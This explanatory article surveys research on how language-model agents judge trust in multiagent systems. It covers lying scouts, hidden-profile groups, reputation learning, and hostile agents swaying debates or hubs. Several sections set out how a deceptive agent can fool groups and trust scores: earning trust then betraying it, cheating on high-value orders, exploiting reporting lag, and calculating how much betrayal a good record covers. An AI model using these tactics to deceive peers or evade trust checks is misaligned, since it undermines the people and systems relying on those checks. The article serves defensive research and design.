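A language-model agent can judge another agent without a scoring formula, by reading its messages, comparing them with what it already knows and deciding what to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the study whose pricing agents colluded, also describes two experiments on this unaided judgement. One tests whether an agent notices a liar, and the other tests whether a group believes an honest member whose evidence nobody else can confirm.

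### Noticing a liar

A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. All its information comes from four scripted scouts. Each reports on part of that world, such as the speed on one road, and their reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

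Because the scouts' reports overlap, a listener can find the liar. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on the north road and at 50 on the south road. Two honest scouts report 40 for the north road and the liar reports 100. If the listener averages the three reports, it gets 60 and takes the slower road. If it notices that the third report contradicts the other two, it can ignore that scout from then on.

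Anthropic used two policies as baselines. "Trust everyone" averages all reports and ignores contradictions, while "learn who lies" stops using the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. In general, newer models came closer to an ideal listener that identifies the liar perfectly.

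The lying scout does not adapt its lies to the listener's strategy. A scout that had studied the "learn who lies" rule would lie only about roads that no other scout can see. Two liars could do more damage by agreeing on a false speed, because together they would contradict an honest scout and the listener would drop the honest one. More sources should help a listener as long as the liars among them are few and act separately. Results with one liar among four scouts are weak evidence about a market with 50 sources, a dozen of which collude.

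### Believing a lone witness

The opposite mistake is to ignore an honest agent because nobody else can confirm its evidence. Psychologists study it with *hidden profile* tasks. In these tasks, all members of a group receive facts that favour a wrong option, and some members also receive facts that nobody else has and that favour the right one.

In Anthropic's version, four agents discuss two options, such as two investments or properties, and then vote. The group succeeds if a majority votes for the option better supported by the private facts. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models succeeded 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A single coin toss for the whole group would have succeeded 50 per cent of the time, so most models did worse than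 chance, as one would expect of groups that follow deliberately misleading evidence.

Anthropic concludes that the two experiments call for opposite changes in how much agents trust each other. General scepticism protects a listener from a lying scout, but it also silences the honest dissenter in a hidden profile group. General trust helps the dissenter but also the liar. Adjusting trust with a "simple dial" to fix one problem therefore makes the other worse.

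Anthropic argues that people avoid this problem because their trust is conditional and institutions support it. For example, courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents have few such institutions. All the models in the study understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't proof, but they did not tend to act on this unless prompted.

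### Is there really only one dial?

An agent can tell the two situations apart by whether other agents contradict a report. In the scout experiment, other scouts contradict the liar, but in the hidden profile task, nobody else has information that could contradict the dissenter's private fact. An agent that discounts contradicted reports and accepts uncontradicted ones could do well in both. Mythos 5 came out ahead in both experiments, so the two skills seem compatible.

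The dilemma is harder to escape when nobody can check a claim and someone might gain by lying. Suppose three buyers recommend a supplier, and a fourth reports that its own laboratory found hairline cracks in the parts. An honest witness and a competitor's accomplice would send the same message. If buying cracked parts would cost the purchasing agent 100 and switching to a more expensive supplier costs 20, it should switch whenever the probability that the report is true exceeds 0.2. It should therefore sometimes act on a warning that it believes is probably false. If switching cost 80, the probability would have to exceed 0.8. The right amount of scepticism depends on the stakes and on what the witness could gain, so no fixed level is right for both orders. A hostile buyer can also exploit the low threshold by raising alarms that are hard to check and cost little to act on.

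Distrust may also not be what makes hidden profile groups fail. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models from four developers on 65 hidden profile tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. In one task, four agents choose an evacuation site. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and that the route there crosses a bridge. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so each agent has to mention a detail that may seem unimportant to it.

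To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could use the facts once they heard them, but the groups had failed because they agreed on an answer before anyone mentioned those facts or asked for them.

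Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. Discussion didn't fully make up for missing facts in human groups either. On three of the tasks, 38.5 per cent of people chose correctly after a discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent of people who had all the facts from the start.

Telling the agents to share everything worked much less well than forcing them to, and GPT-4.1 groups reached only 46.7 per cent on three tasks. They did better with a fixed procedure, reaching 80 per cent on the 18 tasks, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. Over two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

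Li and colleagues also told some agents to dissent. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. A designer therefore can't assume that the amount of dissent that helps one model will help another.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller runs the discussion. After every message, it measures how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree and whether anyone has added new evidence. It then requests an explanation, a new fact from the agent that has spoken least, or a challenge from the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. In tests with 12 models, this raised accuracy compared with fixed speaking orders, and sometimes the groups did better than agents that all had every fact.

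These results suggest that a group can get its members to speak up without making them more trusting. But the private facts in these tasks were true, and agents that accept almost every fact they hear would probably also accept a false one. A liar in the system of Babu and colleagues could get a turn to speak by disagreeing or staying quiet. Knowing which agents are honest therefore becomes more important when agents share evidence better.

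### Learning from an agent's record

One way to make trust conditional is to base it on an agent's past performance. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Context Learning* that models often fail to do this even when given the record. They gave small models a question, two other agents' answers, and a transcript of five earlier questions that one of those agents had always answered correctly and the other always incorrectly. The researchers then trained the models with rewards for correct final answers, and the models became quite accurate.

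To test whether the models were using the record, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong peer, and its accuracy would have fallen sharply. But the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent, because it was mostly judging the answers and largely ignoring who had given them. It judged them poorly, though, and its accuracy fell to 48.7 per cent when both peers were wrong.

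Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) splits the task into two steps:

1. The model sees only the earlier questions and the peers' answers to them. It writes an assessment of each peer or, in another version, names the most trustworthy one. It hasn't yet seen the new question, so a persuasive new answer can't influence its assessment.
2. The model receives its own assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the old transcript. It then gives its own answer.

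The researchers also trained two small models on these steps by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In one version, the model earned one reward for naming the reliable peer in the first step and another for answering correctly in the second. Larger models followed the two steps without extra training.

In the hostile test, one of the four peers always argued for the correct answer, and the other three argued confidently for wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 90 general-knowledge questions when the model also saw the peers' reasoning and had to name the most trustworthy peer. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record gives a wrong answer to the new question.

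| Model | Alone | With peers but no record | With ECL | With ECL, trusted peer turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 87.8 | 98.9 | 65.6 |

The gains are useful, although the test was so small that one question is worth 1.1 points. The gains were less consistent when the weaker peers were honest but incompetent. In that setting, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash on 40 hard science questions fell from 92.5 to 85 per cent. The strong peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, so the model had little to learn from it.

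The transcript doesn't show which of the earlier answers were correct. The model has to grade them itself, so it can recognize a reliable peer only if it knows enough about the subject. On the science questions, the larger models tested identified the right peer at least 85 per cent of the time, while the two small models did so only 40 to 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. ECL is therefore least dependable when an agent knows little about the subject and most needs help from its peers.

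The misleading peers in this test answer every question wrong, and none tries to earn trust first. The last column of the table shows what a peer could achieve by earning it. Three of the four models did worse than they would have alone, and only GPT-5-mini often overruled the peer it trusted.

The damage was greater when Gemini 3 Flash saw only the peers' answers and wrote a free-form summary of their records. Its accuracy then fell from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent when the trusted peer turned hostile. If a share f of the peers with perfect records turn hostile on the new question, the model's expected accuracy is 96.7 − 50f per cent. When f exceeds 0.22, this is lower than the 85.6 per cent it achieves alone. This threshold assumes that all questions are equally important, but a hostile peer would wait for an important one.

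Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying on a peer that later fails or falls under someone else's control. As a partial remedy, they had the model work out its own answer separately and consider it alongside its peers' answers. When all four peers were wrong on the science questions and the model saw only their answers, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash with ECL from 35 to 55 per cent. The same model scored 90 per cent with no peers.

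### Trust without good evidence

Agents that remember one another also form reputations without being told to, and these can be misleading. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had agents running on GPT-5.1 play *Avalon*, a game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions and two evil players, who know each other's roles, try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission and everyone votes on it. After each game, the agents learn all the roles and write notes about the other players, which they keep for later games.

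Ellawela counted the positive words, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", in each player's notices from the first 20 games of a 50-game series. In the games that followed, the two players with the best reputations joined mission teams 46 per cent more often than the two with the worst.

But the game assigns roles at random each time, so a player's loyalty in one game is no evidence of its loyalty in the next. All the players ran on the same model. The extra invitations were therefore probably misplaced trust, unless the notes helped the agents recognize how each player behaves when it is lying. The agents described the same player differently depending on its role. They called one player "straightforward" 27 times after games in which it was good and never after games in which it was evil. They wrote these descriptions after learning the player's role, though, so the difference may only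 reflect hindsight.

Some agents noticed the problem, including one in game 35 that warned that relying on past games could be "a trap" if a trusted player was evil this time. In a separate comparison of games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games when agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't. Memory may have helped the good side a little, but the difference could be due to chance.

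Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed so that others would trust them. This happened in 9 of 12 five-player games when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget, and in 27 of 76 when it had a low one. The samples are small, and the prompts told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy. Still, the result suggests that more reasoning can help the deceiver as well as its targets.

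An agent can gain influence even without a track record. Buyl and colleagues had two copies of a model exchange a few friendly messages, after which one tried to change the other's mind on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions. The argument on each question was always the same, and the small talk was unrelated to the question, yet it raised the share of successful attempts by about 16 to 18 percentage points, averaged over three models.

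The trust-building methods that made the models easier to persuade in this test also tended to do so in a second test, about politicians (a correlation of 0.88). An operator may therefore be able to gauge how easy an agent is to manipulate by first trying to persuade it in a trial.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Even an accurate judgement is useless if the agent doesn't act on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects. Each deal settles five issues, such as budget and location, and needs four of the five votes. Every agent has private preferences and a minimum it should accept. One agent pretends to bargain in good faith but aims to make every negotiation fail.

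After each game, the agents score one another from 0 to 1. In one version they report good and bad observations, and the Beta formula turns these into scores. In another they use a fixed list of criteria, and in a third they choose their own. The agents carry only the scores into the next game and forget the conversation.

The agents were good at finding the saboteur. By the fifth game, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments in the main setting. But agents given the scores without instructions on how to use them didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores. The researchers then added instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal in a second setting, where one of the honest parties was a hard bargainer and the agents chose their own criteria.

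| What the agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| Scores only | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| Scores and instructions | 68.5 | 52.5 |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0 | 31.0 |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5 | 33.5 |

The last two rows are controls, and they show that the instructions work much better with real information about the other parties. The researchers focused on these two models because the others either accepted too many deals below their own minimum or already reached agreement in more than 94 per cent of games, which left little room for improvement.

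Sarker and colleagues define the *trust-agreement gap* as the difference between the agreement rate a model could reach by making the best use of its scores and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but the gap must be at least as large as the improvement from any one instruction. To measure this improvement, the researchers gave the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions to Grok agents that had instructions. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores, so the scores were already good enough to support more agreement. With two hard bargainers, the rate rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

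The voting rule helps explain why this information is wasted. A deal needs four votes and the saboteur will almost always refuse, so all four honest parties have to accept. Once an honest party has identified the saboteur, it should realize that its refusal will block the deal. Yet in the main setting, with two hard bargainers, around 90 per cent of failed games between Gemini agents with scores included a proposal that met every honest party's minimum but failed because one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. For Grok, the figure was up to 48 per cent. The bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but recognized in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its own vote was decisive.

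## How far can one hostile agent sway a group?

Suppose six purchasing agents discuss which supplier to use, and one of them secretly works for a bad supplier. In each round, every agent reads the others' arguments and may change its mind. The hostile agent has only one vote, so it has to persuade the others. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes such discussions with a model of how people in a group influence one another, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

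### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

An agent's opinion is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round, agent i's new opinion is

bᵢ(t+1) = γsᵢ + (1 − γ)αbᵢ(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

with these symbols:

- sᵢ is the agent's prior belief, which it held before the discussion.
- bᵢ(t) is its opinion in round t.
- γ is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to its prior belief.
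- α is its resistance to peers. It sets how the remaining weight is divided between the agent's own current opinion and its neighbours' opinions.
- wᵢⱼ is the trust weight it gives to neighbour j. Each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

Suppose an agent starts 90 per cent sure that supplier A is best, while its neighbours average 30 per cent. If γ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, its new opinion is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63.

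When opinions stop changing, each agent's final opinion is a mixture of its prior belief and its neighbours' average. The neighbours' share of this mixture is the agent's susceptibility, ψ:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

For the agent above, ψ is 0.82. Doubling its stubbornness to 0.2 would lower ψ to 0.67.

### One agent that never changes its mind

If the honest agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its position eventually converts everyone connected to it, directly or through others. It doesn't need to be competent or especially trusted. Suppose five honest agents are certain that supplier A is best, have a resistance of 0.5 and give each of their five peers a weight of 0.2. The attacker insists on supplier B. In each round, the honest agents lose a tenth of their remaining belief in A, which falls to 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.04 after thirty.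 Cutting the attacker's weight to 0.02 slows the loss to 1 per cent a round, but the honest agents still end up with B if the discussion goes on long enough.

Some stubbornness prevents this complete capture. Abedini and colleagues then ask when a wholly stubborn attacker dominates, which means that its prior belief makes up more than half of the group's average final opinion. In a fully connected group of N agents, where everyone hears everyone else, this happens if the honest agents give the attacker a weight of

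w > ((N − 2) / N) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ)

With six agents and equal weights, w is 0.2. If ψ is 0.8, the threshold is (4/6) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.167, which is below w, so the attacker dominates. If ψ is 0.7, the threshold rises to (4/6) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.286, which is above w, so the attacker does not dominate.

Crossing the threshold increases the attacker's influence only modestly, from 0.43 to 0.54 of the average opinion. That average includes the attacker's own opinion. The attacker's share of the honest agents' opinions rises from 0.32 to 0.44.

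Dominating the average is also different from winning a vote. If all the honest agents start with the same opinion, the model implies that they switch to the attacker's answer when the probability they initially give the right answer exceeds the probability they give the attacker's by less than ψw/(1 − ψ). This threshold is 0.8 when ψ is 0.8, and 0.47 when ψ is 0.7. Agents that start with probabilities of 0.9 for the right answer and 0.02 for the attacker's would therefore resist an attacker that dominates, while agents that start with 0.5 and 0.1 would give in to one that doesn't. An attacker that can choose when to act is more likely to succeed if it waits for a question on which the others are unsure.

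### The attacker's position

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with groups of six agents, using six language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one testing common sense and the other asking which software tool suits a request. They told the attacker to defend a random wrong answer for ten rounds. They then measured the attack success rate on the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present. This rate is the share of honest agents' answers to those questions that were right at the start of the attacked discussion and wrong at the end.

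They compared a fully connected group with a star, in which the outer agents talk only to a central agent (the hub). The table shows the measured success rate and the attacker's share of the group's average opinion under the model, assuming equal trust weights.

| Attacker's position | Predicted share, ψ = 0.7 | Predicted share, ψ = 0.8 | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
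| Fully connected group | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Edge of a star | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The three positions rank in the same order by share and by success rate, although the two measure different things. The model used also matters a great deal. With one fixed set of personality prompts, the success rate averaged over the positions ranged from 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.49 for the much smaller Ministral-3-14B.

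In the model, lowering trust weights doesn't help against a hostile hub. An outer agent hears only the hub, and its trust weights must add up to 1, so the hub gets all the weight however little the agent trusts it. The hub's share of the average opinion is 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N, which doesn't depend on w. In a group of six, the hub contributes more than half of the average opinion whenever ψ exceeds 0.4. The outer agents can protect themselves by relying more on their own judgement, or the designer can let them talk to one another. Many agent systems have this star shape, with an orchestrator at the hub that hands out work and collects the results.

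Real trust scores can do more than the model allows. In the experiments, agents that received trust scores were also told to include themselves in the ranking, so an outer agent could respond to a low score for the hub by keeping its own opinion. With scores based on test questions, a non-adapting attacker's average success rate across the three positions fell from 0.22 to 0.03 against Qwen3-235B groups. If the positions were weighted equally, the rate at the hub was at most 0.09.

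### How well the model fits

The Friedkin-Johnsen model accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' stated opinions (an R² of 0.85 to 0.98), depending on the language model and question set. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, R² was still 0.77 to 0.97. However, opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, which makes the last few rounds easier to predict.

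The prompts may also explain part of the fit. Highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift their beliefs by 70 to 80 per cent when a peer gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones by 30 to 40 per cent when a peer exposed a real gap. The equation describes agents that move a fixed fraction of the way towards their peers, so agents that followed these instructions would tend to fit it.

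He, Zhang and colleagues also tested the opinion-dynamics model in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026). Most language models followed it, and Mistral Large fit worst. Ministral fit worst in the study by Abedini and colleagues. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) identifies biases that the opinion-dynamics model leaves out and that don't depend on the agents' initial opinions. If such a bias moves all the agents towards the same answer, the model may count that drift as persuasion. The ranking of the three positions is therefore more reliable than the exact thresholds, because the researchers measured the ranking directly.

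### One deceiver in a layered team

A group can also be vulnerable without any discussion. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a *mixture of agents*, in which language models work in layers. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final agent, the aggregator, combines these into one response.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare responses with those of an early GPT-4 model. A team with Llama 3.1 70B as its aggregator won 49.2 per cent of these comparisons. With one deceptive agent in the team, its win rate fell to 37.9 per cent, which eliminated the benefit of using a team.

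The damage was greater in a reading test where the aggregator couldn't see the text and the other agents each had only part of it. A Mixtral aggregator answered 38 per cent of questions correctly by itself and 93 per cent with honest helpers. One deceiver in the second layer, arguing for a wrong answer and against the right one, reduced this to 44 per cent. In Friedkin-Johnsen terms, an aggregator that hasn't seen the text has little prior belief, so its ψ is close to 1. It also receives answers from only three agents, and the honest ones may not have the passage they need to refute the deceiver.

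Larger aggregators were harder to fool, although a model with 405 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 70 billion. Position mattered here too. When Wolf and colleagues told three deceivers to ignore other agents' answers, the deceivers did more damage in the second layer, close to the aggregator, than in the first. Deceivers that used the first layer's honest answers did less damage in the second layer because the truthful material weakened their case, so a determined attacker would ignore those answers.

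### Longer and larger debates

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether honest agents are more likely to see through a liar when they debate for longer or when more honest agents take part. In each debate, the agents answered a question, read one another's reasoning, revised their answers and took a majority vote. One agent argued for a wrong answer throughout.

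Over three rounds of debate among three agents, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in GPT-3.5 groups, depending on the question set, and changed by between −6 and +9 points in GPT-4o groups. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds didn't help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Increasing the group from two agents to six raised final accuracy, but accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion.

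These models are old, but newer evidence also suggests that extra rounds of debate don't protect a group. In *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for debates, attacks succeeded about equally often with one, two or three rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that extra rounds add little to honest debates either, so a designer can keep debates short without losing much. Shorter debates at least limit the slow capture that the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts for agents without stubbornness.

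A more skilful attacker can do much more damage. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, found that one agent trained to persuade cut the accuracy of a four-agent debate from 69 to 25 per cent. The attack also worked in larger groups, although training the honest agents against it largely removed the effect. Experiments in which the attacker only follows a prompt may therefore underestimate the danger.

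An attacker may be able to do harm without changing the group's answer. In *MADBench*, attacks aimed at the answer succeeded in about 28 per cent of cases, whereas attacks aimed at triggering an unauthorized action, such as reading or writing data, almost always succeeded. Voting offers little protection against such actions if a single agent can take them without the group's approval.

### What each defence costs

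The Friedkin-Johnsen model suggests three defences: adding honest agents, making them more stubborn, and giving the attacker less trust. But the equation does not account for whether an opinion is true, so an honest witness that is right and never changes its opinion has exactly the same influence as an attacker in the same position. Adding agents or making everyone more stubborn therefore weakens both equally, and only the trust weights can be set differently for each.

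With equal weights and a ψ of 0.8, a fully connected group needs at least seven agents to keep the attacker from dominating it. It needs 12 if ψ is 0.9 and 22 if ψ is 0.95. In experiments by Abedini and colleagues, increasing the group from four agents to eight generally lowered the attack success rate, but it helped less when the attacker was the hub.

This calculation assumes that the attacker's share of attention shrinks as the group grows. If the attacker is so persuasive that everyone keeps giving it a weight of 0.3, it dominates a group of any size when ψ is 0.8. That could be why adding agents did so little to stop the decline in accuracy that Amayuelas and colleagues observed. Long arguments may be one way to hold attention. Ko, Shin and colleagues found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that an agent deciding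 on behalf of a group became less accurate when its hostile peers made longer arguments, as well as when they were more capable or more numerous.

Larger groups take more computation to run. If every agent reads every other agent's message, six agents read 30 messages a round and 12 read 132. A lone honest witness also loses influence as the group grows. With a ψ of 0.8, its share of the others' opinions falls from 0.44 in a group of six to 0.27 in a group of 12.

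Changing who is in the group can help more than enlarging it. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), three Llama 3.1 70B agents debated hard mathematics problems and finished with 42 per cent of their answers correct. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced one of them, the honest agents' accuracy was 71 per cent if the newcomer was honest and 22 per cent if it was hostile. On these figures, the replacement raises expected accuracy if the newcomer's probability of being hostile is below 59 per cent (29/49). The researchers' formula gives a break-even point of 98 per cent, but it uses only the share of answer changes that were harmful, which was already 89 per cent in the original group.

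Using a different model for one of the honest agents can also help when an attacker is already present. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents initially solved. With two honest Llama agents and a hostile one, at least one honest agent ended up with a wrong answer on 31 per cent of these problems. Replacing one honest Llama agent with an honest GPT-OSS-120B reduced this to 6 per cent. Part of the improvement may simply be due to replacing a weaker, easily misled model with a stronger one.

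Abedini and colleagues prompted honest agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive, which lowered attack success for most models. Combining both traits worked best, but Ministral remained highly vulnerable whatever its prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues tried a simple warning that a peer might be hostile, which helped most models but not all.

The drawback of lowering ψ is that honest agents also learn less from one another. In a fully connected group, two agents whose prior beliefs differ by 0.6 end up 0.12 apart if ψ is 0.8, but 0.30 apart if ψ is 0.5. A stubborn agent that is wrong can also mislead a group, even if it isn't hostile. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three honest models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3 per cent of cases and persuaded one of the other models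 324 times, yet it was among the least accurate of the three.

Lowering only the attacker's weight lets the honest agents keep influencing one another. In the group of six with a ψ of 0.8, halving the attacker's weight to 0.1 reduces its share of the average opinion from 0.54 to 0.40. To get the same result by making agents more stubborn, the group would have to lower everyone's ψ to about 0.67.

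This defence disrupts honest consensus the least, but it requires knowing which agents to distrust, and a mistake can silence an honest dissenter. Stubbornness doesn't reliably identify a hostile agent, since a lone agent with good evidence should also hold its position. Abedini and colleagues instead set each agent's weight by grading it on questions with known answers, but an attacker can pass by answering honestly until the test ends.

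## What if an agent earns trust in order to betray it?

An attacker that answers honestly until a test ends is using an old strategy. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied relationships in which one party must decide whether to trust another without knowing its motives. The other party may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. Only actions can show that someone is reliable, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend until it can gain more by betraying the trust it has earned.

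### When betrayal pays

Suppose a client leaves for good the first time a supplier cheats it. The supplier then gains from cheating only if it makes more than the client's trust would be worth later. A hostile agent in this position therefore tells the truth while the stakes are low. For example, if the supplier could steal 1 on each of the next 20 orders and 100 on the one after that, it will deliver 20 perfect orders and cheat on the 21st.

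The client learns nothing from those 20 orders. Say it was 90 per cent sure at the start that the supplier was a friend. A friend would have delivered all 20, and so would a patient enemy, so by Bayes' rule the client should still be 90 per cent sure. But the supplier's Beta score has risen from 0.5 to 21/22, or 0.95. If an enemy would instead be impatient and cheat on a random tenth of its orders, 20 perfect deliveries should make the client 99 per cent sure that the supplier is a friend.

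A common precaution is to start with small orders and increase them. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models this with a manufacturer that shares what it knows about demand with a retailer that may secretly have other interests. When the possible conflict is large, both sides do best if the stakes grow over time, because the prospect of bigger business gives a disloyal retailer a reason to behave well.

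In one of the paper's examples, the relationship lasts ten periods and the retailer is 90 per cent likely to be disloyal. A disloyal retailer behaves perfectly for the first six periods, so the manufacturer's belief that the retailer is loyal stays at 10 per cent. After that, disloyal retailers begin to betray with some probability, so the manufacturer's belief that a still well-behaved retailer is loyal rises, reaching 50 per cent by the last period. A disloyal retailer always betrays in that period, which carries three quarters of the relationship's total value because the stakes quadruple each period. Starting small keeps a disloyal partner useful for longer, but the manufacturer still faces a 50 per cent chance of betrayal in the largest deal.

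A liar can also lie more often when it is trusted more. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes one policy in which a seller passes off a poor product as a good one with probability r/α. Here r is the buyer's current trust, from 0 to 1, and α, which is at least 1, is higher for a more cautious seller. With an α of 2, the seller lies about a poor product 40 per cent of the time when trust is 0.8 and 10 per cent of the time when trust is 0.2.

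Calibration is difficult against such a seller because the score changes the behaviour it is meant to predict. If the score estimates how often the seller is honest about poor products, a score of 0.8 is too high (the true figure is 0.6) and a score of 0.5 is too low (the true figure is 0.75). Only a score of 2/3 is still correct after the seller reacts to it.

### Cheating published trust models

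*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested sellers designed to exploit trust models in a simulated marketplace. Sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit when they delivered and all of it when they cheated. Buyers discovered a fraud only after 14 days and always reported truthfully. The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 honest ones, 250 that cheated on a random half of their sales, and 250 that used the strategy under test.

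Two of the strategies don't need any false reports:

- *Value imbalance*: the seller is honest on cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones, while keeping its ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. The supplier with 95 honest small jobs and five dishonest large ones did the same.
- *Reputation lag*: the seller exploits the delay between a fraud and the fall in its score. A supplier agent that takes 100 orders a day could cheat 1,400 times in 14 days before the first complaint counted. In the test, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then opened new accounts.

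Besides the Beta system and TRAVOS, Kerr and Cohen tested three models. In Tran and Cohen's model, buyers learn only from their own purchases. In Yu and Singh's, buyers with too little experience ask their neighbours. In Kerr and Cohen's own model, Basic Trunits, sellers must deposit units of trust before each sale, in proportion to the sale's value. They earn more units if they deliver and lose the deposit if they cheat.

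The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 days.

| Trust model | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 |
| Beta reputation | 63 | 126 | 59 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 |

Designers usually test their models against random cheating, and four of the five models made it less profitable than honesty. Value imbalance, however, was more profitable than honesty under four of the five. These figures imply that, under the Beta system, only about 19 per cent of the cheaters' revenue came from goods they never delivered.

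TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system here because its buyers stop asking others once they have enough experience of their own, so they missed the warnings when a familiar seller began to cheat. The reputation lag attack failed against both models, apparently because buyers had pooled their reports, already knew some reliable sellers and preferred them to new accounts.

Kerr and Cohen point out that a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because they chose the cheaters' settings arbitrarily and never tuned them. On the other hand, two thirds of the sellers in this market were cheats, which made it unusually hard for buyers to find honest ones.

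Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because a seller that has made only small sales hasn't earned enough units for the deposit on a large one. But a seller with steady business keeps earning units it doesn't need, and it can use the surplus to cheat. A deposit worth less than the fraud also won't deter a seller that is about to leave the market.

Keeping the formula secret offers little protection. Kerr and Cohen also tested cheaters who ran several accounts at once and used a different tactic on each, such as returning under a new name. These cheaters earned 2.9 to 68 times as much as honest sellers, even though they didn't know which trust model they faced.

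### How much betrayal a good record covers

A supplier that does know the formula can calculate how much it can cheat before its score falls too low. The table compares the Beta score with and without a forgetting factor for a supplier that delivers 40 good orders and then cheats on every order until its score is below 0.5.

| | No forgetting | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 40 good orders | 0.98 | 0.92 |
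| Betrayals in a row before the score falls below 0.5 | 41 | 7 |
| Good orders then needed to reach 0.8 again | 127 | 13 |

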